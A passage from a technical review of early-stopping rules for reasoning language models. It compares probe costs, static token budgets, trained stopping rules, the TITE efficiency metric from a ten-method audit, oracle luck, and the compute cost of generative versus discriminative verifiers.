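Dong and colleagues focus on three values of the price *p*. With a KV-cache fork, *p* is 0. Through an API that charges the normal input price, *p* is 0.25, assuming input costs a quarter as much as output. If the provider recognises the repeated text and bills it at a tenth of the input price, *p* is 0.025. These values are realistic, if slightly low. In the list prices given in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), uncached input costs roughly a quarter to a third as much as output.

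For the ages problem, suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and each provisional answer has 5. The trained rule stops at 512 tokens after five probes. Each probe re-sends the prompt and the reasoning so far, which adds up to 500 prompt tokens and 0 + 128 + 256 + 384 + 512 = 1,280 reasoning tokens. The total is therefore 512 + 25 + 1,780*p*. The table compares this rule with a static budget of 768 tokens and a version of the trained rule that probes only at 0 and 512 tokens.

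| Policy | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.025 | *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 1,065 | 1,065 | 1,065 |
| Static budget of 768 tokens | 773 | 795 | 990 |
| Trained rule, five probes | 537 | 582 | 982 |
| Trained rule, two probes | 522 | 540 | 700 |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.25, the five-probe rule's saving falls from 49.6% to 7.8%. If the rule needed a sixth probe and stopped at 768 tokens, it would cost 1,460 at *p* = 0.25, or 37% more than full reasoning. Longer traces make this worse because each new probe re-sends everything written before it.

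The results on whole benchmarks follow the same pattern. The table shows savings with Qwen3-32B at a 5% limit. For the last column, the calibration questions are used to choose between the static budgets and four versions of the trained rule, which differ in their number of checkpoints.

| Benchmark and price | Static budget | Trained rule, 14 checkpoints | Chosen by calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
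| GSM8K, *p* = 0 | 33.6% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| GSM8K, *p* = 0.025 | 32.6% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| GSM8K, *p* = 0.25 | 23.6% | 0% | 25.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, *p* = 0 | 33.4% | 19.2% | 31.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, *p* = 0.025 | 32.6% | 5.3% | 30.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, *p* = 0.25 | 25.5% | 0% | 23.3% |

The zeros mean that every threshold within the error limit used more tokens than full reasoning, so the procedure fell back to full reasoning. Without this fallback, an operator could use far more tokens. In the July version, one stopping rule for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K saved 32.2% of total tokens with a KV-cache fork, but used 120.9% more tokens than full reasoning when every probe re-sent the trace.

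The break-even price is the value of *p* at which the trained rule and the static budget save the same amount. For the rule with 14 checkpoints, it was between 0.026 and 0.079 on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, the four settings where the trained rule's lead is best supported. These values are all far below the price of uncached input, and even a provider's discount for cached input may not preserve the lead. For example, if uncached input costs a third as much as output, and cached input costs a tenth as much as uncached input, *p* is 0.033, which is above the lowest break-even price.

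Probing less often makes the saving shrink more slowly as the input price rises. Dong and colleagues tested one schedule with checkpoints at 0, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and another with only 1,024 and 4,096. But a sparse schedule has fewer chances to stop a trace soon after its answer settles, and fewer earlier answers to judge stability from. At the full input price, choosing among the schedules and static budgets saved only 1.4 points more than the static budget alone on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B. A static budget is therefore the sensible default for an API that bills all input.

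A rule that uses hidden states avoids most of this overhead because it needs a provisional answer only when it stops. Dong and colleagues trained a simple one on Qwen3-8B. With a KV-cache fork, it saved 14.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the static budget's 13.7% and far less than the 25.2% saved by the rule based on provisional answers. With *p* = 0.25, it saved 9.5%, compared with 7.1% for the static budget and nothing for the rule based on provisional answers. On MMLU-Pro, the static budget saved more than either rule in both settings. An API doesn't expose hidden states, so only operators who run the model themselves can use this rule. For them, 0.25 is an assumed weight for reprocessing the text rather than an actual price.

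### Counting the tokens in a provisional answer

Even with a KV-cache fork, the result can depend on how one counts the tokens in a provisional answer. The main results count tokens up to the first line break, where a deployed system would stop generating. Many answers are only a few tokens long, but in the July version Dong and colleagues counted every probe as the maximum of 48 tokens because they had not recorded the actual lengths.

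This difference alone changes which method saves more on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B. When actual tokens are counted, the trained rule saves 45.7% and the static budget 34.1%. When each probe is counted as a flat 48 tokens, the savings are 23.8% and 33.1%. The static budget's saving hardly changes because it probes only once. Averaged over all 15 settings, the flat count reduces the trained rule's saving from 22.7% to 12.6%, well below the static budget's 20.2%.

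Counting a flat 48 tokens per probe overstates the usage of a system that stops at the line break, but not of one that lets the model keep writing after its answer. When Dong and colleagues counted everything up to the natural end or the 48-token cap, the trained rule saved 26.7% on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, again less than the static budget did. The stop condition for probes can therefore determine which policy uses fewer tokens.

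### A different error limit

Which policy was better also depended on the error limit. When Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison at limits of 10%, 15% and 20%, the sign of the increment changed at least once in 8 of the 15 settings. The table shows the increment in five settings.

| Benchmark and model | 5% limit | 10% limit | 15% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | +17.0 | +18.3 | +20.5 | +13.2 |
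| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-7B | −8.2 | −1.4 | +4.7 | +10.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | −14.3 | −3.9 | −4.4 | +2.0 |
| AQuA, Qwen3-8B | +10.4 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | +7.0 | +3.7 | −6.9 | −7.1 |

Some of these reversals are small compared with the variation between splits. The reversal for R1-Qwen-7B on GSM8K is large, but it may come from the grid of budgets. This model ends its reasoning after fewer than 200 tokens on average, so steps of 128 tokens leave few useful budgets. The static budget's saving stayed at 17.7% as the limit rose from 10% to 20%, probably because the next shorter budget was no reasoning at all.

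The looser limits are also less relevant in practice. At a 15% limit, the trained rule saved 68.9% of the tokens on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, but accuracy fell from 96.8% to 85.1%, a drop few operators would accept on grade-school mathematics.

### Letting the calibration questions decide

Since neither policy is better everywhere, an operator can certify both and deploy the one that uses fewer tokens. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, each must pass at 97.5%. With no losses, this takes at least 72 calibration questions instead of 59.

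At the 5% limit, this selection saved an average of 23.7% over the 15 settings, compared with 22.7% for always using the trained rule and 20.5% for always using the static budget. Choosing the better policy in every setting would have saved 26.0%. Outside GPQA-Diamond, the selection was at most 4.0 points worse than the better policy.

On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, testing a second policy alongside the trained rule saved 7.6%, while testing the trained rule alone saved 19.2%. The savings fell because the calibration set has only 99 questions. Testing a second policy raises the required confidence from 95% to 97.5%. A setting may lose one question at 95%, but none at 97.5%.

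The trained rule needs labelled questions for training in addition to those for calibration. With only 50 training questions, it kept at least three quarters of its increment in two of seven settings and less than half in four. Dong and colleagues estimate that, where the trained rule keeps its lead, it takes 330 to 1,480 requests to save as many tokens as were spent on collecting such a small training set. This estimate does not include the work of labelling.

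### Moving a policy to another task

The error limit is valid only for questions like those in the calibration set. Dong and colleagues calibrated each policy on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another with the same model, which gave 44 ordered pairs. The static budget and the trained rule each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 pairs, with maximum risks of 50.8% and 45.0%, respectively.

Most failures came from moving to a task with longer traces. In the 22 pairs where the calibration task had the shorter traces, the static budget exceeded the limit 17 times and the trained rule 16 times. With Qwen3-8B, for example, policies calibrated on GSM8K cut more than 70% of the tokens on MATH-500, but the static budget lost 22.6% of the questions and the trained rule lost 21.6%.

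The trained rule may not adapt to a new task better than the fixed token budget does, even though it responds to each trace. Its classifier learned from the old task how long reasoning usually takes and what confidence level usually accompanies a correct answer, and both can change.

In the opposite direction, from longer traces to shorter ones, the policies were usually safe but wasteful. The static budget saved 6.7% on average, compared with 24.3% if it had been calibrated on the new task. The trained rule saved 14.8%, compared with 28.0% if calibrated on the new task.

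Choosing the budget or threshold again on questions from the new task brought the average risk below the limit in all 44 pairs. This also restored the static budget's full saving, but the trained rule's saving depended on the model. With the Qwen3 models, the static budget saved 21.1%, the old classifier with a new threshold saved 23.1%, and a retrained classifier saved 28.2%. With the R1 models, the static budget saved 19.4%, the old classifier 8.2%, and a retrained classifier 14.3%.

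Recalibration works only if the operator notices that the questions have changed, which is hard to see from ordinary traffic. When the rule stops the model early, the operator can't tell whether full reasoning would have produced a correct answer. To estimate the current risk, the operator has to let the model finish its reasoning on a sample of requests with known answers. Real traffic probably changes more gradually than a switch from one benchmark to another, so these failure rates show that the rule can fail when the questions change, but they shouldn't be used to predict how often it will fail in deployment.

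### How far the results extend

All four models are open-weight and have at most 32 billion parameters. Wang, Xue and colleagues ran a partial check on seven newer reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B, using five multiple-choice benchmarks. They stopped each trace early and passed the last 1,000 or so tokens to Jev, a separate model that scores the answer options without writing any text. For each model-benchmark pair, they tuned a token cap and an adaptive policy on four fifths of the questions, allowing up to one point of accuracy loss, and tested both on the rest.

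The token caps saved 63.3% of the cost of full reasoning and lowered accuracy by 0.13 points. The adaptive policies saved 71.3%, after counting the cost of all checks, and lowered accuracy by 0.58 points. The adaptive policies therefore saved 8.0 points more but lost a further 0.45 points of accuracy. In the same study, shortening a uniform budget from 2,000 to 1,500 tokens saved an extra 5.0 points for the same 0.45-point loss. Stricter caps may therefore have achieved a good part of the adaptive policies' extra saving.

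As in the study by Dong and colleagues, the benefit varied a lot by benchmark. It was largest on GPQA-Diamond, at 21.0 points of compute for a further 1.76 points of accuracy, and zero on MMLU-Pro.

Changing the model itself can save more tokens than either policy. Dong and colleagues tested AdaptThink-7B, a version of R1-Qwen-7B trained to reason less. It used 36.4% fewer tokens than the original on GSM8K and 56.3% fewer on MATH-500, with slightly higher accuracy on both. The best stopping policy on the original model saved 19.6% and 24.9%. But on MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink saved only 19.6%, compared with 28.5% for the static budget, and 9.5% of all questions were ones that the original model got right and AdaptThink got wrong.

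The tasks in the main comparison have short answers that a program can grade. When Dong and colleagues tried tasks that require sorting lists of words or completing sequences of brackets, 24% of the probes reached the 48-token cap before the answer was complete, so they left these tasks out. The results don't cover long answers such as essays or programs.

The main runs also used only one trace per question, and a model that samples its words can write a very different trace each time. In two settings, Dong and colleagues repeated the procedure with two more sets of traces. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, the increment stayed between 15.7 and 19.4 points. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, it ranged from −5.2 to +3.4, so the static budget's lead there is not reliable.

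The comparison also depends on what counts as the answer after full reasoning. The main results use a probe at the end of the trace, so early and final answers are produced in the same way. The alternative is the response that the model writes on its own after it finishes reasoning. The choice made little difference to the increment for the Qwen3 models on mathematics. But the R1 models work out much of the solution to GSM8K problems in the response, and their responses were 6.0 and 13.0 points more accurate than the probes. Using the response as the reference changed R1-Qwen-7B's increment on GSM8K from −8.2 to +10.1 points, and R1-Llama-8B's from −1.3 to +1.7.

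## Ten stopping methods replayed on the same reasoning traces

Dong and colleagues tested only simplified versions of published stopping rules. A November 2026 audit by Nguyen and colleagues stays closer to the originals and compares ten published methods on the same reasoning traces from five open-weight models: Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, R1-Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

The eight benchmarks cover three domains. The mathematics and science benchmarks are AIME26, MATH500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro. The code benchmark is a set of 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The factuality benchmarks are TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, and 4,507 yes–no questions from HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise made-up information.

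### How replay works

If each method ran live, the model would have to write ten traces per question, and some methods would look better only because they got better traces. Replay uses one trace for all of them:

1. The model answers each question once with full reasoning, up to 32,768 tokens, and the researchers store the trace.
2. They step through the stored trace. Wherever at least one method would check, they close the reasoning and generate a single probe, long enough for the method that needs the most tokens. Each method gets the trace up to that point and only as much of the probe as it would normally request.
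3. When a method decides to stop, the model writes a final answer from that point, up to 2,048 tokens. The other methods continue along the trace.
4. A method that never stops gets the answer from full reasoning.

A method's token total on a question includes its reasoning, final answer, probes and any temporary answers. Nguyen and colleagues assume that resuming from the server's cache is free, the least expensive of the pricing cases that Dong and colleagues considered.

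Replay gives the same stopping decisions as a live run if the trace, decoding settings and probes are the same and the method doesn't change what the model writes next. The audit leaves out methods that change the trace, for example by suppressing words like "wait", because replay can't represent them.

A live run would also sample a new trace, and the method might stop at a different point. Nguyen and colleagues used three runs for AIME26 and GPQA-Diamond but only one for the other benchmarks, so most of the results don't show this variation. Pagadala checked replay against real early stopping on 600 questions with a looped model, and the stopping depths and answers all matched. That model scored fixed answer options instead of sampling text, so the check supports the replay procedure but not the use of a single sampled trace.

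### The methods and their settings

These are the methods whose results appear below:

- Statistical Early Exit, from *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, stops when phrases that express uncertainty become too frequent.
- DEER requests a trial answer at words like "wait" and stops if the model assigns high probability to the answer's tokens.
- EntroCut, which Yan, Liu and Wang introduced in *EntroCut* (2026), checks at similar words and stops if the entropy of the next few tokens is low.
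- DynaSor requests an answer every 128 tokens and stops when at least four of the last five agree.
- PUMA, from *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, looks for repetitive reasoning and then checks that the trial answer is stable and confident.
- DTSR-1 asks the model to rate whether its reasoning so far is sufficient.
- Thought Calibration, by Wu and colleagues, applies a small classifier to hidden states.
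- TERMINATOR, from *TERMINATOR* (2026), uses a larger classifier that contains a full transformer layer.

The other two methods are CoDE-Stop, which tracks confidence, and Answer Convergence, which waits for ten matching answers in a row.

Nguyen and colleagues retrained Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR only on mathematics problems, so the code and factuality questions differ from anything these methods saw in training. Each method has essentially one setting, so the audit compares single operating points rather than whole curves.

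For code, the researchers tested altered versions of the methods, raising the probe limit from the usual 20 tokens to 100 and multiplying the thresholds by 0.99. Twenty tokens are enough for an answer that is a number or a letter, but the first 20 tokens of a program are mostly imports and a function header, which reveal little about whether the model has solved the problem. The code comparison leaves out DynaSor, PUMA and Answer Convergence because they would need a complete program at every check.

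### Target-Integrated Token Efficiency

Nguyen and colleagues score each method with Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE), which compares how many tokens the method and a hindsight oracle each need to reach a series of accuracy targets. For each question, the oracle cuts off the reasoning at the smallest of twelve budgets, between 512 and 32,768 tokens, that gives a correct answer.

The calculation starts with the cumulative success-cost curve *F*(*c*), which is the share of all questions that a method answers correctly at a cost of at most *c* tokens each. The accuracy targets are

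*a*(*q*) = *a*₀ + *q* (*a*_H − *a*₀),

where *a*₀ is the accuracy with no reasoning, *a*_H is the oracle's accuracy, and *q* rises from 0.001 to 1 in 1,000 equal steps. For each target, *C*(*q*) is the smallest cost at which the curve reaches *a*(*q*). The method's efficiency at that target is the oracle's *C*(*q*) divided by its own, capped at 1. If the method never reaches the target, its efficiency there is 0. TITE is the average over all 1,000 targets.

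Suppose there are four questions, A to D, and the model answers only A correctly without reasoning. The oracle answers all four correctly, using 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens respectively. A stopping rule answers A, B and C correctly after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, but stops on D after 1,500 tokens with a wrong answer. The targets then range from 25% to 100% accuracy.

| Correct answers needed | Share of targets | Oracle's requirement | Rule's requirement | Efficiency |
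|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One third | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 3 | One third | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 |
| 4 | One third | 4,000 | Never reached | 0 |

The rule's TITE is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. Each requirement is the most compute used on any single question needed to reach the target, rather than the total compute used on all the questions up to that point.

### TITE against simpler scores

One alternative is a linear utility, which is accuracy minus λ times the mean number of tokens. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) trains a stopping policy to maximise this utility, and interprets λ as the increase in expected accuracy that justifies one more token. With λ = 0.00001, 1,000 more tokens must raise expected accuracy by one percentage point to be justified. With the largest values the paper uses, 0.0001 and 0.0002, they must raise expected accuracy by 10 and 20 points.

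Another alternative is the accuracy gained over no reasoning, per token. The table applies all three scores to the example, assuming that answering with no reasoning takes 50 tokens and that full reasoning takes 8,000 tokens on each of A, B and C and 32,000 on D, where the model finds the right answer and later abandons it. The utility uses λ = 0.00001.

| Policy | Accuracy | Mean tokens | TITE | Linear utility | Points gained per 1,000 tokens |
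|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25% | 50 | 0 | 0.25 | – |
| 1,000 tokens for every question | 50% | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 26.3 |
| Stopping rule | 75% | 2,125 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 24.1 |
| Same rule, but D runs to 32,000 tokens | 75% | 9,750 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 5.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 14,000 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 100% | 1,875 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 41.1 |

The 1,000-token budget gains more accuracy per token than the stopping rule, although it answers one fewer question correctly. The rule has the higher utility here, but the budget would have the higher utility if λ were above about 0.00022.

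Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gain-per-token ratio to Yan and colleagues, who instead divide the relative token saving by the relative accuracy loss. That score becomes very large when the loss is close to zero and is undefined when the loss is zero. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC23, a set of competition problems, EntroCut lost 0.2 points of accuracy and scored 25.7, while DEER lost 4.8 points and scored 1.4. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) avoids this problem by taking a weighted harmonic mean of accuracy and efficiency, which prevents token savings from fully making up for lost accuracy.

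The argument for TITE is that it reflects how correct answers are distributed across token counts, which accuracy and mean tokens don't show. Two methods with the same accuracy and mean tokens can differ in TITE if one uses fewer tokens on the questions it answers correctly. TITE also doesn't require choosing λ.

But the example shows that TITE does not count tokens used on questions the method always gets wrong. The rule scores 0.33 whether it stops on D after 1,500 tokens or lets the model run to 32,000, although the mean rises from 2,125 to 9,750 tokens. This is because a question contributes to *F*(*c*) in proportion to how often the method answers it correctly, so a question it never answers correctly contributes nothing. On AIME26 and GPQA-Diamond, which have three runs, the tokens in a wrong run do count if another run on the same question was right, because the token count is averaged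 over all three. On the other benchmarks, tokens used on wrong answers never count.

A method therefore gets no credit for giving up early on a question that the model can't solve. *From Long to Short* (2025) argues that an efficiency measure should include the cost of incorrect answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) includes it by dividing the number of correct answers by all tokens generated. By that measure, the rule's score falls from 0.35 to 0.08 correct answers per 1,000 tokens when D runs to 32,000. But answering with no reasoning would score 5, so the measure is a poor guide for choosing a policy. Kaiser and colleagues mainly use it to diagnose whether a model is inefficient because it runs out of tokens, makes mistakes or writes too much.

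Nguyen and colleagues don't address this gap when they argue for TITE. But they also plot accuracy against total tokens, including those from wrong answers, and these plots support their main finding that the methods fall well short of the oracle.

### What the ten methods achieved

The table shows results for gpt-oss-20b. Each pair of numbers gives accuracy and TITE, averaged over the benchmarks in the domain.

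| Policy | Mathematics and science | Code | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.381 | 0.385 | 0.536 |
| Full reasoning | 0.824 | 0.510 | 0.611 |
| Statistical Early Exit | 0.824 / 0.191 | 0.514 / 0.038 | 0.609 / 0.060 |
| PUMA | 0.799 / 0.278 | Not tested | 0.605 / 0.110 |
| DEER | 0.773 / 0.381 | 0.528 / 0.074 | 0.594 / 0.095 |
| EntroCut | 0.773 / 0.380 | 0.478 / 0.098 | 0.595 / 0.096 |
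| DTSR-1 | 0.704 / 0.281 | 0.464 / 0.141 | 0.600 / 0.086 |
| Thought Calibration | 0.661 / 0.216 | 0.458 / 0.104 | 0.602 / 0.119 |
| TERMINATOR | 0.450 / 0.089 | 0.410 / 0.051 | 0.549 / 0.036 |
| Hindsight oracle | 0.894 | 0.624 | 0.703 |

Statistical Early Exit matches the accuracy of full reasoning on mathematics and science but saves few tokens. It is designed to stop early only on questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Most benchmark questions are well-posed, so it rarely stops early.

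DEER's TITE is twice as high, but its accuracy is 5.1 points lower. An operator who can't accept that loss would prefer Statistical Early Exit or full reasoning, despite their lower TITE.

The results tables give no TITE for full reasoning or static budgets. Statistical Early Exit can serve as a proxy for full reasoning because it so rarely stops, but there is no proxy for a static budget. This omission is serious because the static budget saved more than the single-signal rules in most of the settings that Dong and colleagues tested.

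The highest TITE in the audit is 0.468, for Thought Calibration with Gemma 4 E4B on code. Its accuracy was 0.387, compared with 0.415 for full reasoning. TITE scores aren't directly comparable across models or benchmarks, because the oracle and the no-reasoning baseline change with both. On code, for example, Statistical Early Exit scores 0.303 with Gemma 4 E4B and 0.038 with gpt-oss-20b. Much of the difference between the two models therefore doesn't come from how well a method chooses its stopping point.

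No method has the highest TITE in all 15 combinations of model and domain, and seven different policies lead at least once, including ties. One of the seven is Nguyen and colleagues' own hybrid, which stops according to votes from DEER and EntroCut. They chose its voters and voting threshold by TITE on the same benchmarks, which gives it an advantage over the other methods.

On factuality questions, stopping early can be worse than not reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.524 with no reasoning and 0.569 with full reasoning, but 0.465 with DEER and 0.459 with EntroCut. Seven of the ten methods scored below the no-reasoning baseline, although they used more tokens. Stopping a trace early may leave the model uncertain about points that further reasoning would have resolved.

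### Luck in the hindsight oracle

The oracle solves a question if any of its twelve attempts is correct. Since the model samples its answers, some successes are luck. If a model guessed independently at every budget, the oracle would solve 99.98% of yes–no questions, or 1 − (1/2)¹². With four answer options, it would solve 96.8%. On free-text questions where a guess is right 1% of the time, it would solve 11.4%.

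Real attempts are far from independent because they build on the same trace. The oracle's accuracy on factuality ranged from 0.609 to 0.743 across models, well below what pure guessing would give. But its lead over full reasoning follows the pattern expected from luck. Averaged over the five models, the lead was 7.8 points on mathematics and science, 9.2 on code and 11.1 on factuality, even though full reasoning improved on no reasoning by only 5.0 points on factuality. A similar pattern would appear if further reasoning really did lead models to abandon correct answers, so these averages can't separate the two explanations.

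Lucky successes reduce every method's TITE in two ways. They raise the oracle's accuracy, which puts the highest targets further out of reach. They also let the oracle reach the other targets with fewer tokens, because it counts the earliest correct answer even if the next attempt would be wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that their oracle searches only twelve budgets, while an ideal one would consider every token position. With so few budgets, the oracle may miss earlier stopping points, which makes it too weak. Searching more positions would fix this but would also give the oracle more chances to pick a budget where the sampled answer was correct by luck. A fairer oracle could choose the budget using one set of sampled answers and then score a fresh answer at that budget.

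In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9% using an oracle that checks after every reasoning step. They argue that the lost correct answers are not random fluctuations, because the model abandoned a correct answer more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where guessing is easier. This is some evidence against pure luck, but free-form questions may also be harder or produce longer traces, and either would give the model more chances to change its answer.

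Models often change their answer and then change it back within a few steps. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) counted about three of these brief changes per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions. An oracle that takes the first correct answer can stop during one of them. The oracle in *Settle* is stricter because it requires the answer to stay correct from that point on.

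*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026), which studies models that search for documents over several rounds, also uses an oracle that stops early only on questions that the full run answers correctly. The oracle matches the full run's accuracy by design, so luck can't raise its accuracy, but luck can still make the possible savings look larger.

### Correct answers that don't last

Nguyen and colleagues measure how often a correct early answer is followed by a wrong one. For each correct answer, they take the answers that other methods gave later on the same trace and calculate the share that were wrong. This share ranged from 0.83% for gpt-oss-20b on AIME26 to 20.59% for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval.

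A model that answered correctly 80% of the time at every position, regardless of its reasoning, would have a rate of 20%, so the 20.59% doesn't mean that further reasoning spoiled a fifth of the correct answers. The rate also depends on where the other methods stopped.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate real reversals from this noise. For a sample of questions, they chose random stopping positions and generated eight answers at each. They measured how much accuracy fell from earlier positions to later ones, and subtracted the fall that sampling noise would produce if the true accuracy never decreased. The remaining drop averaged 1.17 percentage points, and the largest was 3.56, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Reversals are therefore real, but much smaller on average than the first measure suggests.

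On one TruthfulQA question, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning initially marked options A and B as both correct. It then raised an exception for trade secrets, questioned A and ended with only B, and accuracy did not recover. But many reversals happen without a change in the written answer. A detailed review of 40 traces covered 56 reversals in traces that switched repeatedly between right and wrong. In 23 of these reversals, the answer the model gave when forced to stop changed while its written answer stayed the same. A rule that stops once the written answer settles would miss this instability.

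### Reasoning that continues after the stop

A model may keep reasoning in its answer after a method inserts the closing marker. Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers for new reasoning markers and words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". They found them in nearly 50% of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after early stops, but in almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. The word list is crude, since "actually" can also appear in an ordinary answer.

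Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, use a stricter test that counts only answers in which the model writes the closing marker again. With DEER, this happened on an average of 33.9% of questions for QwQ-32B, 16.3% for R1-Distill-14B and 1.3% for Qwen3-14B. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH, it never happened after a natural stop. It was rare when DEER removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but the rate rose to about 40% when DEER removed more than nine tenths.

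The affected answers were usually more than twice as long as the others, and more than ten times as long for QwQ-32B with DynaSor. A study that counts only the tokens before the stop would therefore overstate the savings. The audit also counts the tokens in the answer, but cuts the answer off at 2,048 tokens, so a model that keeps reasoning may reach that limit before it gives its final answer.

The extra reasoning can be useful. Yan and colleagues deliberately let the model keep reasoning in its answer. When they forced immediate answers, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME25 fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. Koh and colleagues reduced the continued reasoning by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 MATH questions where R1-Distill-14B had kept reasoning, but rose from 86.3% to 89.5% on the other 401, so overall accuracy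 hardly changed.

Ehab and colleagues prevent further reasoning by writing the start of the final answer, leaving the model only to complete it. This makes the token count easier to interpret, but they measure a different policy from one that lets the model finish its reasoning in the answer.

### Weaker support for correct answers

Even when an early answer is correct, the shortened trace may not justify it. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate from 10 to 100 how well the retained reasoning supported the final answer. They tested four methods on four models and four benchmarks, which gave 64 comparisons with full reasoning. In 63 of these comparisons, correct answers had a lower average score after early stopping.

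With DEER, the drop ranged from 3.6 points for Qwen3.5-4B on GPQA-Diamond to 27.0 for Qwen3.5-9B on TruthfulQA. TERMINATOR had the largest drop, 73.0 points for Qwen3.5-4B on TruthfulQA.

Some drop in score is expected because a shorter trace has less room for justification. The drop matters most when someone relies on the trace to check the answer, and less when a program can test the answer directly, as with code. A single judge model assigned the scores from the visible text alone, which may not reflect how the tested model reached its answer. Full reasoning can also fail to support the answer. Among full-reasoning outputs that scored below 50, the judge classed 49.0% as contradicting the final answer and 36.1% as lacking a sufficient derivation.

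## The verifier's own cost and its wrong acceptances

Most of the rules so far use signals from the answering model, and even probing that model can use up the compute saved by stopping early if each probe re-sends the trace. Other rules use a separate verifier to decide whether an answer is good enough to return. The verifier can use more compute than the answers it checks, so a comparison that leaves out its compute can rank the methods incorrectly. It also accepts some wrong answers, which limits accuracy no matter how many attempts the model makes.

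### Splitting a budget between solutions and checks

A generative verifier is a language model that writes out a check of a solution and then gives a verdict. It can check each solution several times, average the verdicts and return the solution with the highest score. Earlier studies compared this method with a majority vote over the same number of solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at the same total compute. For *S* solutions with *V* checks each, the compute is

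*C*(*S*, *V*) = *S* (1 + λ*V*),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. One unit is the compute for one solution, and a majority vote has *V* = 0. The same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, writes the solutions and the checks, so a token takes the same compute in both. For the fine-tuned verifiers λ is 2, because a check could run to 2,048 tokens and a solution to 1,024.

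The table shows how a budget of 45 units is split when λ = 2. The last column is for a model that solves the question on 20% of its attempts.

| Checks per solution | Units per solution | Solutions | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (majority vote) | 1 | 45 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 86.6% |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 67.2% |
| 7 | 15 | 3 | 48.8% |

With more checks, the verifier is better at recognising a correct solution but is less likely to be given one. The 45 solutions in the vote almost certainly include the correct answer, but the vote returns it only if no wrong answer is more common.

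Singhi and colleagues first compared verification with the vote by number of solutions, as is usual, using Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and 32 checks per solution. Verification matched the vote with a quarter of the solutions. But each solution and its checks took 65 units of compute, so by the formula verification needed about 16 times the vote's compute. When they varied the number of checks and plotted accuracy against total compute, verification first matched the vote at 8 times the compute. The vote stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so verification eventually overtook it, but beating the vote's best result by 3.8% took 128 times the compute.

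The other models and tasks gave similar results.

| Solver and task | Compute to match the vote | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over the best vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA-Diamond | Not given | 256× | 2.5% |
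| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The smaller gains are uncertain, because Singhi and colleagues used only 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions. On GPQA, 2.5% is less than two questions. The multiples are also approximate, because the number of solutions doubles from one point on each curve to the next, and λ comes from the token caps instead of the number of tokens the models generated. Still, the vote was more efficient at low budgets in every setting.

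Verification helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH. The verifier's quality also mattered a lot. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached the same accuracy as the prompted version with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute.

Singhi and colleagues estimated how an operator using a generative verifier should split a compute budget *C* between generating solutions and checking them. The number of solutions should grow as *C*^0.57 and the number of checks per solution as *C*^0.39. With ten times the compute, the operator would generate 3.7 times as many solutions and run 2.5 times as many checks on each.

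### Verifiers that only return a score

A discriminative verifier reads a solution once and returns a number without generating any text. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters and compared it with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion. The solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

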